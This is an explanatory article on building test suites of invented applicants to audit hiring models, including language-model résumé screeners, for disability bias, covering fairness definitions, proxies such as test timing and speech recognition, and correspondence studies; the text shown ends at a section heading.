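# Auditing Models for Disability Bias with Test Suites That Represent People with Disabilities

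## What a disability audit suite is and why disability is hard to test for

A disability audit suite is a fixed set of test applications used to check whether an automated decision system treats disabled people unfairly. Each application describes an invented person seeking something the system helps decide on, most often a job. Many of these people have a disability. Before running the tests, the auditor writes down the expected result for each one, which is what a fair model should do. The auditor then runs the model on the applications and compares its decisions with the expected results.

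Disability audit suites are usually built from matched pairs. For example, an auditor takes an application for an accounting job from someone with a degree, a professional certificate and six years of experience, then makes a copy with one added sentence saying that the applicant uses a wheelchair. The original is the base application and the added sentence is the disability signal. The model, which might be a language model that reads résumés or a statistical model trained on a firm's past hiring, gives each version a score, a rank or a yes or no. Wheelchair use has no bearing on accounting work, so both versions should get the same decision. If the model shortlists the base application and rejects the copy, the disability signal is the likely cause. A single changed decision could still have another cause, since some models answer the same text differently on different runs and some may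 react to any extra sentence. An auditor therefore runs many pairs and measures how often the decision changes, and in which direction.

The idea of checking models for fairness with test suites that represent a broad set of disabled people goes back to *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, 2018). Shari Trewin, an accessibility researcher at IBM, proposed it in one sentence and didn't describe how to design such a suite. Most of the paper explains why the usual fairness checks work poorly for disability, and those reasons still affect how anyone has to build a suite.

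### How disability differs from race and gender

Most tests for racial or gender bias in hiring start from the idea that the attribute should make no difference to the decision. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, point out that disability fits this idea less well, and they connect this to the social model of disability. The social model defines an impairment as a condition of the body or mind, and disability as the disadvantage society adds when a person with an impairment meets barriers in their surroundings. The Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, a British campaign group, wrote in *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1975) that "it is society which disables physically impaired people." The older medical model places the whole problem in the person.

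UPIAS wrote only about physical impairment. Scholars and activists have long criticised this narrow focus, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* entry, and an adequate model must also cover intellectual and psychiatric disabilities. Trewin uses the broader definition in the United Nations disability convention and interprets disability as a mismatch between what a person needs and what the available infrastructure provides.

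If two equally skilled blind applicants take different online tests, and only one test works well with a screen reader (software that reads a page aloud), their completion times will be very different. The word "blind" therefore doesn't give an auditor enough information to write a test case. The auditor also has to specify which tool the applicant used, on what task, and with what accommodation, meaning a change to a test, tool or job that lets a disabled person take part on equal terms. Identical treatment can be unfair, because a model that marks down every slow applicant penalises the person whose screen reader worked poorly with the page.

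Disability also takes many forms and degrees, and people can have several disabilities at once. Machine learning finds patterns in examples, and Trewin worries that a given type and severity of disability may appear too rarely in the data for a model to find one. Developers often disregard such records as noise. When they keep them, the model may still predict poorly for the people concerned. Balancing the training data helped when face-analysis systems made more errors on black women than on white men, but it is much harder for disability because there are so many groups to balance.

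Trewin, Basson and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, give a hiring example from a workshop of 40 disability advocates, disabled people, researchers and practitioners. A deaf applicant may be the first person to apply to a firm through a sign language interpreter. A screening model trained on the firm's current workforce has no example of such an employee and will probably exclude the applicant. An audit suite can still include that applicant because the auditor writes the application, but it covers only the people its makers thought of.

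Disability can also change over time. Ward, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Disability items from the current population survey (2008-2015)*, linked the answers that 721,178 people in the United States gave to the same disability questions in successive survey rounds. About 17% reported a disability at some point, but only 3% reported the same set of disabilities every time. Careless answering could explain part of this variation, but Ward and colleagues doubt that it explains all of it, because people with steady answers differed demographically from those whose answers fluctuated. A yes-or-no field in a personnel file cannot distinguish someone who has used a wheelchair since childhood from someone whose depression lifted two years ago and left a gap in their work history.

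Records often have no disability field at all, because people keep the information to themselves. Signal49, a Canadian research organisation, surveyed 1,000 working-age disabled adults in the winter of 2024–25 for *Supporting Employees with Disabilities*. Of these, 57% had disclosed a disability to a prospective employer when applying for a job, and 69% worried that disclosure could hurt their chances of being hired. US law also bars employers from asking applicants about disabilities. Trewin illustrates why people are cautious with the case of ACT, an American testing organisation that was passing college applicants' disability information to colleges and selling it to third parties. Real hiring records therefore seldom show who was disabled. An auditor who invents applicants knows exactly which disabilities each one has and puts nobody's privacy at risk.

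### Group fairness and individual fairness

Trewin uses a running example to compare two definitions of fairness. A job attracts 1,000 applicants, 50 of them disabled. All take an online test, and an AI system uses the test results, résumés and application letters to pick 20 people for interview.

Group fairness requires some measure, such as the selection rate, to be about equal across groups. If disabled people make up 5% of the applicants, they should also make up about 5% of the shortlist. Trewin notes that group fairness does not guarantee the best-qualified shortlist and does not allow for real differences between groups. It also requires knowing who is disabled.

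Suppose the auditor does know. The numbers are still too small for one hiring round to reveal much. If the system picks without any regard to disability, and disabled applicants are as well qualified as the rest, each place has a 95% chance of going to a non-disabled person. The chance that all 20 do is roughly

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

(The exact figure is 35.5%, because nobody can fill two places.) So a fair system returns a shortlist with no disabled people more than a third of the time. A biased system that gives each disabled applicant half the chance of anyone else returns one about 60% of the time. Seeing one such shortlist barely helps to tell the two systems apart. Three in a row would be stronger evidence, since the fair system produces that less than 5% of the time. But the biased system produces it only about one time in five, so a test that required three in a row would usually miss the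 bias.

Pooling all disabled applicants creates a further problem, which more data does not fix. In Trewin's example, five of the 50 disabled applicants use assistive technology such as a screen reader or a magnifier, and they answer slowly because the online test is not fully accessible. Suppose the system scores slow answers as a lack of skill and rejects all five, but treats the other 45 like everybody else. The selection rate for disabled applicants as a whole is then still nine-tenths of the rate for non-disabled applicants, even though every assistive-technology user is rejected. In any single round, the shortlist may well include one of the other 45, and the group measure will then look perfect.

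Looking at the five separately does not help much either. Under a fair draw, each has a 2% chance of a place, so all five would miss out about 90% of the time. Trewin regards testing every possible subgroup as impractical, partly because there will rarely be enough people or enough detail about them.

Removing disability from the data does not protect against bias. The system in the example never received any information about disability, but it did receive the test times, which served as a proxy, a feature that varies with disability.

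Individual fairness instead requires that similar applicants receive similar outcomes. Two people with the same relevant experience and the same test score should be equally likely to get an interview, whether or not one of them is disabled. An auditor can check this by comparing similar applicants, without knowing the disability status of anyone in the real pool. Trewin introduces test suites at this point. They suit individual fairness because real pools contain few near-identical applicants, while an auditor can write as many as the test needs.

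The drawback is that someone has to decide what counts as similar. Computer scientists call this rule a similarity metric, and Trewin warns that each application needs its own and that the metric can introduce bias. If it includes the time taken on the test, the screen-reader user and the sighted applicant no longer count as similar, and the unequal outcome is treated as fair. Trewin suggests using experience and test scores, which is safer but can still introduce bias because an inaccessible test can lower applicants' scores as well as slow them down.

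### Correspondence studies of human employers

Social scientists used invented applicants to test employers decades before anyone tested a model this way. In a correspondence study, researchers write fictitious applications that are alike except for one characteristic, send them to real vacancies and count the replies. In some studies, each employer receives both versions, which form the original matched pair. In others, each employer receives one version at random, and the researchers compare average reply rates.

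Schwitter, Chatzitheochari and Liebe (2025), in *Disability discrimination in hiring*, reviewed 69 experiments on disability, including laboratory and survey studies. In the earliest field test, from 1973, a young male actor interviewed for jobs at 32 factories in Connecticut. He told half of them that he had spent the past nine months travelling and the other half that he had spent them in a mental hospital. He received four offers as the traveller and two as the former patient. The difference is suggestive, but there were far too few offers to draw a firm conclusion.

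The best-known American study, *The Disability Employment Puzzle* (Ameri, Schur and colleagues, 2018), is much larger. The researchers sent applications to 6,016 advertised accounting positions, one to each employer. A third of the cover letters disclosed a spinal cord injury, a third Asperger's syndrome and a third no disability. The researchers chose these conditions because neither should limit an accountant's productivity. Applications that disclosed a disability drew 26% fewer expressions of interest.

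The details appear in the 2015 working paper by Ameri, Schur and colleagues, and several of them matter to anyone designing an audit suite:

- Employers showed interest in 4.87% of the applicants with disabilities and 6.58% of the others. "Interest" includes requests for further documents. For interview invitations alone the gap was 11%, too small in this sample to rule out chance.
- The gap was 34% for experienced applicants. In percentage points it was three times the gap for novices, so better qualifications did not close it.
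- Every cover letter, including the controls, mentioned volunteering for a disability organisation. The disability letters added that the applicant had the condition, and that it did not interfere with the work.

Both sets of applicants had done the same kind of volunteering, so an employer's dislike of it cannot explain the gap. The control is imperfect, though, because the disability letters were longer and included a reassurance that the control letters lacked, and the reassurance itself may have put off some readers. Other features push the estimate down, since many employers probably never read the cover letter and a few may have guessed from the volunteering that a control applicant was disabled.

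Later experiments also find gaps, of varying size. In *Productivity Signals and Disability-Related Hiring Discrimination*, Antinyan, Burn and Jones (2024) applied to about 4,000 finance vacancies in the United Kingdom. In half the letters, the applicant mentioned using a wheelchair and asked for reassurance that the building would be accessible. Those letters drew 15% fewer callbacks. The whole gap came from applications for the less skilled job, financial accounts assistant, where it was 21%. Wheelchair users applying as certified accountants did as well as other applicants, perhaps because accountants were scarce at the time. Extra skills on the CV widened the gap for assistant jobs, because they helped non-disabled candidates but did little for disabled ones. In Sweden, *Disability, Gender and Hiring Discrimination* (2023) reports on about 2,000 applications, in which non-disabled applicants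 received 33% more callbacks than similarly qualified wheelchair users, which means the wheelchair users received about 25% fewer.

An audit of one occupation at one level of seniority can therefore find no gap even when a closely related job shows a large one. The choice of disability limits an audit just as much. Half of the 28 field studies that Schwitter and colleagues list involve wheelchair users, three involve autism, and none involves epilepsy or diabetes.

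The method is easy to apply to models. Antinyan and colleagues sent only one application to each vacancy, because an employer who sees both versions may judge one in light of the other. A model can receive each version in a fresh session, thousands of times, without taking up recruiters' time. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) applied the résumé audit to OpenAI's GPT-4, but showed it both versions together. The model ranked a résumé against the same résumé with disability-related items added, ten times for each pair. More recently, Wang and colleagues found that language models selected disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical ones, whereas human employers in past experiments gave disabled candidates 41% fewer positive responses. The 6% is an average across models, some of which favoured disabled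 candidates.

The cover letter's frank statement of disability carries over less easily. Glazko and colleagues observe that job materials rarely state a disability explicitly and more often refer to it indirectly, such as through an award or a membership. The Canadian survey is consistent with this, since people can disclose at an interview or when they ask for an accommodation, long after a model has processed the résumé.

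## Finding where disability enters the application

Before writing any test cases, the auditor lists everything the system receives about an applicant and works out how a disability could change each item. The list is usually longer than the application form. The EEOC, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, gave these examples of hiring software: résumé scanners that look for keywords, chatbots that reject applicants who don't meet set requirements, video software that evaluates facial expressions and speech, and games that produce a "job fit" score. Applicants can check the résumés they write, but they may never see the response times or voice measurements that the other tools collect.

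Suppose an employer hiring an accountant uses an online form, a résumé, a timed test and a recorded interview. Disability could then affect the outcome in at least six ways, which need different kinds of test case.

| Route | Example | Test case needed |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure answer | The applicant ticks "yes" to a question about disability | Edited form or text |
| Indirect sign | The résumé lists a scholarship for deaf students | Edited text |
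| Proxy in the work record | Medical treatment left an eight-month employment gap | Edited text and dates |
| Time taken on a test | A screen-reader user takes longer over each question | Altered timing data, based on real sessions |
| Speech, face and gaze | An applicant with facial paralysis records a video interview | Recordings of disabled volunteers |
| Inaccessible test | A drag-and-drop task stops someone who can't use a mouse | Live sessions with assistive technology |

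Edited résumés, the usual material of an audit, cover only the first three.

### Forms and résumés

A disclosure answer is the easiest route to test, because the auditor only has to change a field or a sentence. Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ABLEIST*, tested six language models this way. Their prompts gave a job candidate's age and experience and, except in the baseline, stated that the candidate was blind, was autistic or had cerebral palsy. Such a test measures how a model reacts to an explicit statement of disability, which few real résumés contain.

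A request for an accommodation also discloses a disability, but here the auditor has to check how the system handles the request as well as how it scores the applicant. The trade publication ERE Pro describes an automated interview scheduler that could not process a request to move a phone interview to video for captioning. It responded with text from the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) and offered no solution. To pass a test based on this case, the scheduler should have to arrange the video call or refer the request to a person.

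Indirect signs of disability, such as awards and memberships, may take up little space. In the résumés that Glazko and colleagues gave GPT-4, four such items made up less than 7% of the text. The name of a school can also be an indirect sign.

An employment gap is a proxy for disability because some disabled people have gaps from treatment or recovery, but other people have them after a redundancy or while raising children. An auditor can measure the penalty for a gap by adding one to a base application and changing nothing else. The penalty applies to anyone with a gap, so the auditor also needs to know how common gaps are among disabled applicants and other applicants.

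Suppose a model shortlists 40% of applicants without a gap and 20% of those with one. Suppose also that 30% of disabled applicants have a gap, compared with 10% of other applicants. The selection rates are then:

- disabled applicants: 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 20% = 34%
- other applicants: 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 20% = 38%

The impact ratio (the first rate divided by the second) is about 0.89. Disabled applicants do worse even though the model treats every gap identically.

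Another test keeps the gap the same and changes the explanation for it, as the 1973 Connecticut experiment did with the actor's nine-month gap. A model may penalize applicants for the reason for a gap even if it doesn't penalize the gap itself.

### Why deleting the disability field is not enough

Some developers try to prevent bias by withholding the protected attribute from the model, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness. The model in the gap example would meet this standard because it has no disability field. Deleting the field closes the disclosure route only if the applicant hasn't mentioned the disability elsewhere, and it leaves the other five routes open.

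A developer could also remove disability-related awards and memberships, but disabled applicants would then lose credit for those achievements while other applicants kept credit for theirs. A video recording has no separate disability field to delete.

The best large-scale evidence on this point concerns race. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, screened with online games. The games do not explicitly include demographic information, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model it builds. Overall, its models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. US regulators generally look for a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference. Among individual positions with enough data, 10.6% met both conditions for Black applicants.

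This shows that a system can produce large group differences without receiving the group label, and that pooling results across many jobs can hide those differences. Both problems could easily arise with disability, particularly because the games measure traits such as processing speed. However, this evidence doesn't show that the games disadvantage disabled people.

Unawareness also makes bias harder to find. Trewin and colleagues cite research on racial discrimination in which missing category data had this effect.

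### Timed tests and games

The pymetrics system shows how a timing difference can lead to a rejection. Applicants play 12 or 16 games, and the software takes many measurements of their play. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in that role from random people in its database. The model scores each new applicant between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5. On average, about 42% of applications do not get a recommendation, and a hiring manager is unlikely to consider them further.

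An applicant therefore does well by playing like the current employees. If one employee in a hundred plays with assistive technology, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of including none of them (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). The model would then have no example of a successful employee who plays that way.

The vendor also stores each applicant's measurements and reuses them for any application within 330 days. Someone who played during a flare-up of a chronic illness, or without an accommodation they needed, could therefore be at a disadvantage with several employers.

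An auditor with access to the model can easily test the effect of timing by copying an applicant's record, changing the response times and running the model again. Bommasani and colleagues used a similar method for another purpose when they ran applicants' stored measurements through the models for jobs those people had never applied to. The models are deterministic, so any change in the score comes from the change in the data.

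Realistic times are hard to choose. For example, suppose most people answer each question on a 20-question test in one minute. An auditor might simulate a screen-reader user by doubling every time, for a total of 40 minutes. A real user might also take 40 minutes, but spend 70 seconds on each of 15 text questions and four and a half minutes on each of five questions with charts. If the test allows three minutes per question, the simulated user answers every question, but the real user runs out of time on all five chart questions.

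Simulation also leaves out other effects that can accompany slowness, such as fatigue towards the end of the test or rereading a badly labelled page. In a game, a hand tremor may affect accuracy as well as speed, and some people with motor disabilities may be unable to use the games at all, according to a University of Michigan guide (2024). The auditor should therefore record some real sessions first and base the altered timings on them. Invented timings can still show whether a model is sensitive to speed, but not how it would treat a particular group of disabled people.

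#### The accommodation study by Kassir and colleagues

One large study has examined outcomes for people who used accommodations in this kind of assessment. Kassir and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Glazko and colleagues, studied about 400,000 people whom pymetrics assessed for 26 North American employers in 2019 and 2020. Before the games began, the platform offered adjustments for colour blindness, dyslexia and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and about 6% of candidates chose an adjusted version.

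The researchers compared the selection rates of people who used each accommodation and people who did not. The average impact ratios were 1.06 for colour blindness, 1.01 for dyslexia and 1.00 for ADHD, so people who used the accommodations did about as well as everyone else. This is encouraging, especially because candidates could get an adjustment simply by selecting it. At many other employers, according to an article in Just Security, applicants must understand the algorithm well enough to realise they need an accommodation, and then disclose an otherwise invisible disability to ask for one.

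Despite the sample size, the result covers only three conditions, and none of the accommodations was for blindness or a motor impairment. The comparison group also includes disabled people who did not choose an accommodation. If they did badly, they lowered that group's selection rate and made the impact ratio look better.

The averages may hide problems in particular jobs, as they did for race in the later study of the same vendor. The standard deviations of the ratios across models were 0.10 to 0.14. Kassir and colleagues also excluded any model for which fewer than 2% of candidates had chosen the relevant accommodation, which left 17 of the 60 models for colour blindness, 18 for dyslexia and 44 for ADHD. Rarer disabilities would seldom meet such a threshold.

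The study also did not compare the same people with and without their accommodations, so it can't show how much the accommodations helped. An audit suite can test both conditions, ideally with different volunteers in each or with a long enough interval between them to limit practice effects.

### Recorded interviews

In an automated video interview, applicants record answers to a fixed set of questions. Software then extracts features from the recording, and a model uses them to score skills or personality traits, as *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (2023) describes. The features may come from the applicant's words, voice, face or gaze.

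Trewin and colleagues list many people who could do badly in such an assessment for reasons unrelated to their ability. Blind and autistic applicants may not make eye contact, and some applicants may show little emotion in their faces. A stroke or facial paralysis can change someone's expressions, and a speech disorder can change how they sound.

The most detailed recent account from disabled people is *Surveilling Suitability* (Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which draws on focus groups with 11 disabled people in the United States and individual interviews with eight others. Participants expected the systems to reward a narrow idea of how a good candidate looks and sounds. One who had taken an AI interview said, "My tone doesn't always sound how I'm meaning it to." Some described masking, which means hiding signs of a disability by rehearsing answers or controlling their gestures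 and tone. Others objected to short response times and to having no interviewer to clarify questions. For one participant with periods of "brain fog", such clarification was an important accommodation.

Kameswaran and colleagues did not measure interview scores, so their study can't show whether the systems marked these people down, or by how much. Only nine participants had taken an AI interview, including none of the four who were blind or had low vision. No participant was listed as deaf. Some comments were reactions to a vendor's marketing video and to the researchers' explanation of the scoring. The study is more useful as a source of things to test. For example, participants expected a speech impairment to matter more than wheelchair use, which an auditor could check with recordings.

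The auditor first has to find out which features the current product uses. According to *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (2024), the large vendor HireVue stopped its video-based scoring in 2021. Kameswaran and colleagues, however, describe face and eye-contact data as inputs to AI hiring interviews generally. A product that scores only a transcript doesn't need a gaze test, but it still needs a speech test because the software has to transcribe the recording.

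#### Speech recognition errors

Engineers usually measure transcription quality by the word error rate:

(words substituted + words left out + words wrongly added) ÷ words actually spoken.

Suppose an applicant says "I reconciled the accounts every month" and the software transcribes this as "I recommend the accounts every mouth." Two of the six words are wrong, an error rate of 33%. The transcript no longer shows the accounting skill, so a model that reads only the transcript will not give credit for it.

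An auditor can learn little from a vendor's overall error rate about how well the software transcribes applicants with deaf or atypical speech. If 98 speakers have an error rate of 5% and two have a rate of 60%, the average across speakers is only 6.1%. Error rates also vary with the software version, the microphone and the speaker's speech pattern, so a figure for another recogniser is a poor substitute for testing the one in use. The auditor should report each speaker's error rate and check whether the errors affect job-related words. To find out how much of a low score comes from transcription errors, the auditor can correct the transcript by hand and have the model score it again.

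#### Why the recordings should be real

For speech, face and gaze, the test cases should be recordings of disabled volunteers. Matched pairs are hard to make because nobody can remove a person's disability from a recording. Disabled and non-disabled volunteers could give the same scripted answers, but the recordings would still differ in accent, appearance, lighting and much else. The auditor therefore needs many speakers in each group to separate the effect of disability from these differences.

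Recordings simulated by actors or altered with software can test one feature at a time, such as whether the score falls when gaze moves off the camera. However, an actor who looks away may not reproduce the pauses, tone and expressions that accompany this in a particular autistic person. Slowing down a clear recording does not produce the changed consonants of someone with cerebral palsy. Simulated recordings also tend to reproduce whatever their makers believe a disability looks or sounds like.

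Real recordings have weaknesses too. Volunteers may mask out of habit, which would make the system seem to treat people who can't or don't mask more fairly than it does. Some conditions also vary from day to day. One participant in the study by Kameswaran and colleagues found eye contact painful on some days, so a single recording might show such a person on an unusually good or bad day. It helps to record on several days and to ask volunteers not to mask in one session. Unlike invented applicants, volunteers can be recognised, so the auditor needs their consent and must control who sees the files.

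### Tests that applicants cannot finish

If a test is inaccessible, a disabled applicant may never receive a score. About a third of participants in research by the American Foundation for the Blind reported difficulty accessing job applications and screening assessments. An auditor who starts from the scores will overlook anyone who gave up. For instance, the dataset that Bommasani and colleagues analysed contains only scored applications. That was reasonable for their purpose, but an audit based on the same data would miss these applicants.

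Suppose 100 screen-reader users start a test. Sixty finish it, and the system recommends 30 of them. Of 1,000 other applicants, 950 finish and the system recommends 475. Among people who finished, both groups have a selection rate of 50%, and the impact ratio is 1. Among people who started, the rates are 30% and 47.5%, and the ratio is about 0.63. The auditor should therefore count applicants from the first page of the test and record where each person stopped.

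Live sessions are the only reliable way to test this route. Volunteers use their own screen readers, switches, magnifiers or speech-input software, with their usual settings. An automated accessibility checker can find a button without a label, but it can't show whether someone can finish the task within the time limit. A sighted employee with a borrowed screen reader is also a poor substitute, because they will probably be slower than an experienced user on a well-made page, and may glance at the screen to get past an obstacle that would stop a blind applicant.

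### When the test measures a trait linked to disability

Accessible software and extra time do not help if the test measures something that a disability affects and the job doesn't require. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) raised this problem in a complaint about Emotify, a hiring test that Criteria Corporation markets as a measure of "emotional intelligence". Applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions.

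The national ACLU and its Northern California affiliate filed the complaint with the California Civil Rights Department on October 6, 2026. According to the ACLU (2026), Emotify closely resembles clinical tests for autism and related conditions, and may screen out qualified people who have them. It also argues that the test probably counts as a disability-related inquiry or a medical examination, which California law and the ADA forbid before a conditional job offer. The complaint also raises concerns about other Criteria products, including its personality and cognitive tests and its AI tools for video interviews and proctoring (monitoring test takers).

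The complaint asks the department to investigate these allegations. The ACLU's announcement gives no pass rates for autistic applicants and includes no response from Criteria. The resemblance to a diagnostic test is a good reason to expect lower scores among autistic people, but it doesn't show how large the difference is or how employers use the scores.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (2024), an American advocacy organisation, studied how disabled workers experienced computer-based hiring assessments. Government Technology reported that Michal Luria, a researcher at the organisation, argued that the emotional-intelligence test in the study did not accurately measure emotional intelligence or the ability to handle an emotionally complex situation at work. Participants disagreed about whether such assessments could be made more accessible.

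To test Emotify, an auditor would need autistic and non-autistic volunteers to take it in live sessions, because editing résumés or altering timings would not change the answers that produce the score. The volunteers should already do the relevant job, and the auditor should have separate evidence of how well they do it. If autistic accountants do the work as well as their colleagues but score much lower, the score is a poor basis for rejecting autistic applicants for accounting jobs. For a job such as counselling, where reading emotions may be part of the work, the auditor would also have to establish whether matching photographs to descriptions predicts how well someone does the job.

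## Defining similar applicants and the result a fair model should give

Once the auditor knows where disability can appear in an application, they need to set an expected result for each test case. This is easy for the wheelchair user applying for the accounting job, who should get the same decision as the base application. It is harder for a blind applicant who took longer on a test because they used a screen reader. The auditor has to decide how similar this applicant is to a faster sighted one, and how much their outcomes may differ.

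### Individual fairness as a formula

The standard definition of individual fairness comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. A model is fair if, for every pair of applicants x and y,

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

- M is the model, and Mx is the set of probabilities it gives applicant x, such as an 80% chance of the shortlist and a 20% chance of rejection.
- d(x, y) is the similarity metric. It gives the distance between the two applicants for the job in question, from 0 (alike in everything that matters) to 1 (completely different).
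- D is the distance between their outcomes. One simple choice is the statistical distance: take the difference in probability for each outcome, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the total.

Suppose the model gives the base application an 80% chance of the shortlist and the wheelchair user's copy a 65% chance. Then

D = ½ × (|0.80 − 0.65| + |0.20 − 0.35|) = 0.15.

The two applicants are equally qualified, so the distance d between them is 0, and the model fails because their scores differ by 0.15. If the second applicant also had two years' less experience and the auditor set d at 0.2, the model would pass with the same gap, even if the wheelchair accounted for all of it. Pairs with a distance of zero are therefore the most sensitive tests.

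The formula suits probabilities better than yes-or-no decisions. If a model shortlists everyone who scores 70 or more, nearly identical applicants with scores of 69 and 71 get opposite outcomes. Dwork and colleagues work with models that choose outcomes partly at random, so the chance of being shortlisted can rise gradually with the score. Few employers would want to choose applicants this way, so an auditor can instead compare the scores from before the cutoff, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

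The auditor's metric can also use facts that the model never receives. Dwork and colleagues point out that this lets their definition be used to check an existing model as well as to build one. When judging how similar two applicants are, an auditor can consider whether either uses a screen reader, even if the hiring system records only their times.

This definition seems close to how people think about hiring. When asked what fairness meant to them, participants in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) overwhelmingly gave answers that matched individual fairness. But the formula only limits how differently a model may treat people. Fleisher (2021) points out in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* that a system that rejects every college applicant satisfies it. A suite therefore also needs pairs in which one applicant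 is clearly stronger and should get a better result.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a different comparison. They compare each person with the same person in an imagined world where that person belonged to another group. Applied to disability, a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the applicant not been disabled:

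P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a).

A is disability status, a is the applicant's actual status and a′ is the alternative. X is the rest of the record, and x is its value for this applicant. U covers background traits that disability did not cause, such as knowledge of accounting. Ŷ is the model's decision and y is any decision it could make. The left side is the chance of that decision for the applicant as they are, and the right side is the chance after changing their disability status and everything in the record that depends on it.

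Take an invented applicant, Daniel, who is blind and spends 45 minutes on a test. Suppose recorded sessions show that using a screen reader adds 15 minutes on this test. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the background trait from the record. Without the obstacle, Daniel would need 45 − 15 = 30 minutes.
2. Change his status from blind to sighted.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on that status. His time becomes 30 minutes.

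A model that rewards speed scores the second version higher, so it is not counterfactually fair.

An ordinary matched pair would miss the problem. If the auditor deletes the words "uses a screen reader" and leaves the time at 45 minutes, a model that uses only accuracy and time gives both versions the same score. But the edited copy describes a sighted person who needed 45 minutes, and that person works more slowly than Daniel. Kusner and colleagues point out that two people from different groups can have identical records but different underlying traits. A counterfactually fair model may then score them differently.

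They also prove that, in a simple linear case where group membership affects the record but not the quality being predicted, a model fitted to the record alone is unfair. The same kind of model becomes fair when it also receives group membership, because it can subtract the group's effect. Deleting the disability field can prevent this correction. For example, a hiring model can take 15 minutes off Daniel's time only if it has a record that he used a screen reader.

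If the disability signal is the only part of the record that disability has affected, a matched pair tests both definitions. The definitions give different results when disability has also affected test time, education or work history, and effects on education and work history are the hardest to handle. For example, an applicant might have four years of experience but would have had six without two years of medical treatment. Under the strict definition, the model must treat the four years as six. An employer could reasonably object that the applicant has only four years of experience.

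For such cases, Kusner and colleagues offer a version in which someone lists the unfair routes from group membership to the decision and allows the others. Their example adapts the dispute over admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, when women were rejected more often because they applied to more competitive courses. They consider that difference acceptable if applicants chose their courses themselves. A hiring auditor might similarly treat any effect of extra test time on the decision as unfair, but accept that an applicant without a required licence cannot do the job yet.

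*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) stresses that anyone using a counterfactual must first choose which imagined world to consider and how to judge its closeness to the real one. For example, a hearing version of someone born deaf might have had a different school, first language and career. Kusner and colleagues accept that data cannot fully test assumptions about what would have differed, because infinitely many sets of causal equations fit the same observations.

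Counterfactual fairness is therefore most useful to an auditor for effects that live sessions can measure, such as added test time. According to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), incomplete demographic information prevents the direct use of counterfactual measures. This is not a problem with invented applicants.

### How the metric changes the verdict

Suppose Ruth, who is sighted, takes the same test as Daniel. Each answers 18 of the 20 questions correctly, so their accuracy is 0.9. Ruth takes 30 minutes of the 60 allowed and Daniel takes 45. The model converts time into a speed score, 1 − (minutes ÷ 60), which gives Ruth 0.5 and Daniel 0.25. It then calculates each applicant's chance of the shortlist as 70% accuracy and 30% speed:

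- Ruth: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78
- Daniel: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.705

The distance between their outcomes is 0.075. A second model ignores time and gives both applicants 0.9, so its distance is 0.

The auditor could measure the distance between Ruth and Daniel in at least three ways. The first uses only the difference in accuracy. The second averages the differences in accuracy and raw speed, giving ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.125. The third takes the same average after subtracting the 15 minutes that the screen reader added.

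| Similarity metric | Distance between Ruth and Daniel | Model that scores time (gap 0.075) | Model that ignores time (gap 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0 | Fails | Passes |
| Accuracy and raw time | 0.125 | Passes | Passes |
| Accuracy and adjusted time | 0 | Fails | Passes |

The model that scores time treats Daniel the same way under every metric, but whether it passes depends on the metric used. Including raw time in the metric builds the disadvantage into it, as Trewin warned.

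Accuracy alone is better when speed doesn't matter for the job, but adjusted time is better when it does, because it still separates fast workers from slow ones. A sighted applicant who took 45 minutes without such an obstacle would be 0.125 away from Ruth and could fairly receive a somewhat lower score.

The auditor should record the metric before seeing any results, because it is easy to find one afterwards that lets a model pass. Dwork and colleagues wanted metrics to be public and open to revision. They expected a regulator would typically impose the metric or a civil rights organisation would propose it, so the company whose model is being tested would not choose it.

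### Three kinds of expected result

Many test cases do not need a numerical distance between applicants. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divides a candidate's attributes into those that are relevant to the job and those that are not. Two candidates with the same relevant attributes are equally qualified. A candidate who has all the relevant attributes of another, plus at least one more, is better qualified. The paper tests nine language models on pairs built this way, using signals of race and gender. The same rules work for disability, with an addition for accommodation.

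#### No change when an irrelevant signal is added

This result applies when the disability is irrelevant to the job and has not affected anything else in the application. The wheelchair user applying for the accounting job is a clear case. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025) describes another, with three candidate profiles that share a name, gender and race. The candidate answers yes to a question about disability in the first profile, answers no in the second and chooses not to answer in the third. A fair model should treat all three alike. Including the third profile can show whether a model penalises people for keeping the information private.

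The meaning of "no change" depends on the system. If it gives scores, they should be equal. If it compares two candidates, it should rate them equally qualified. If it has to choose one, it should choose each about half the time. Castleman and colleagues found that models allowed to decline to choose did not reliably decline when the candidates were equally qualified.

#### No loss of rank when a real achievement is added

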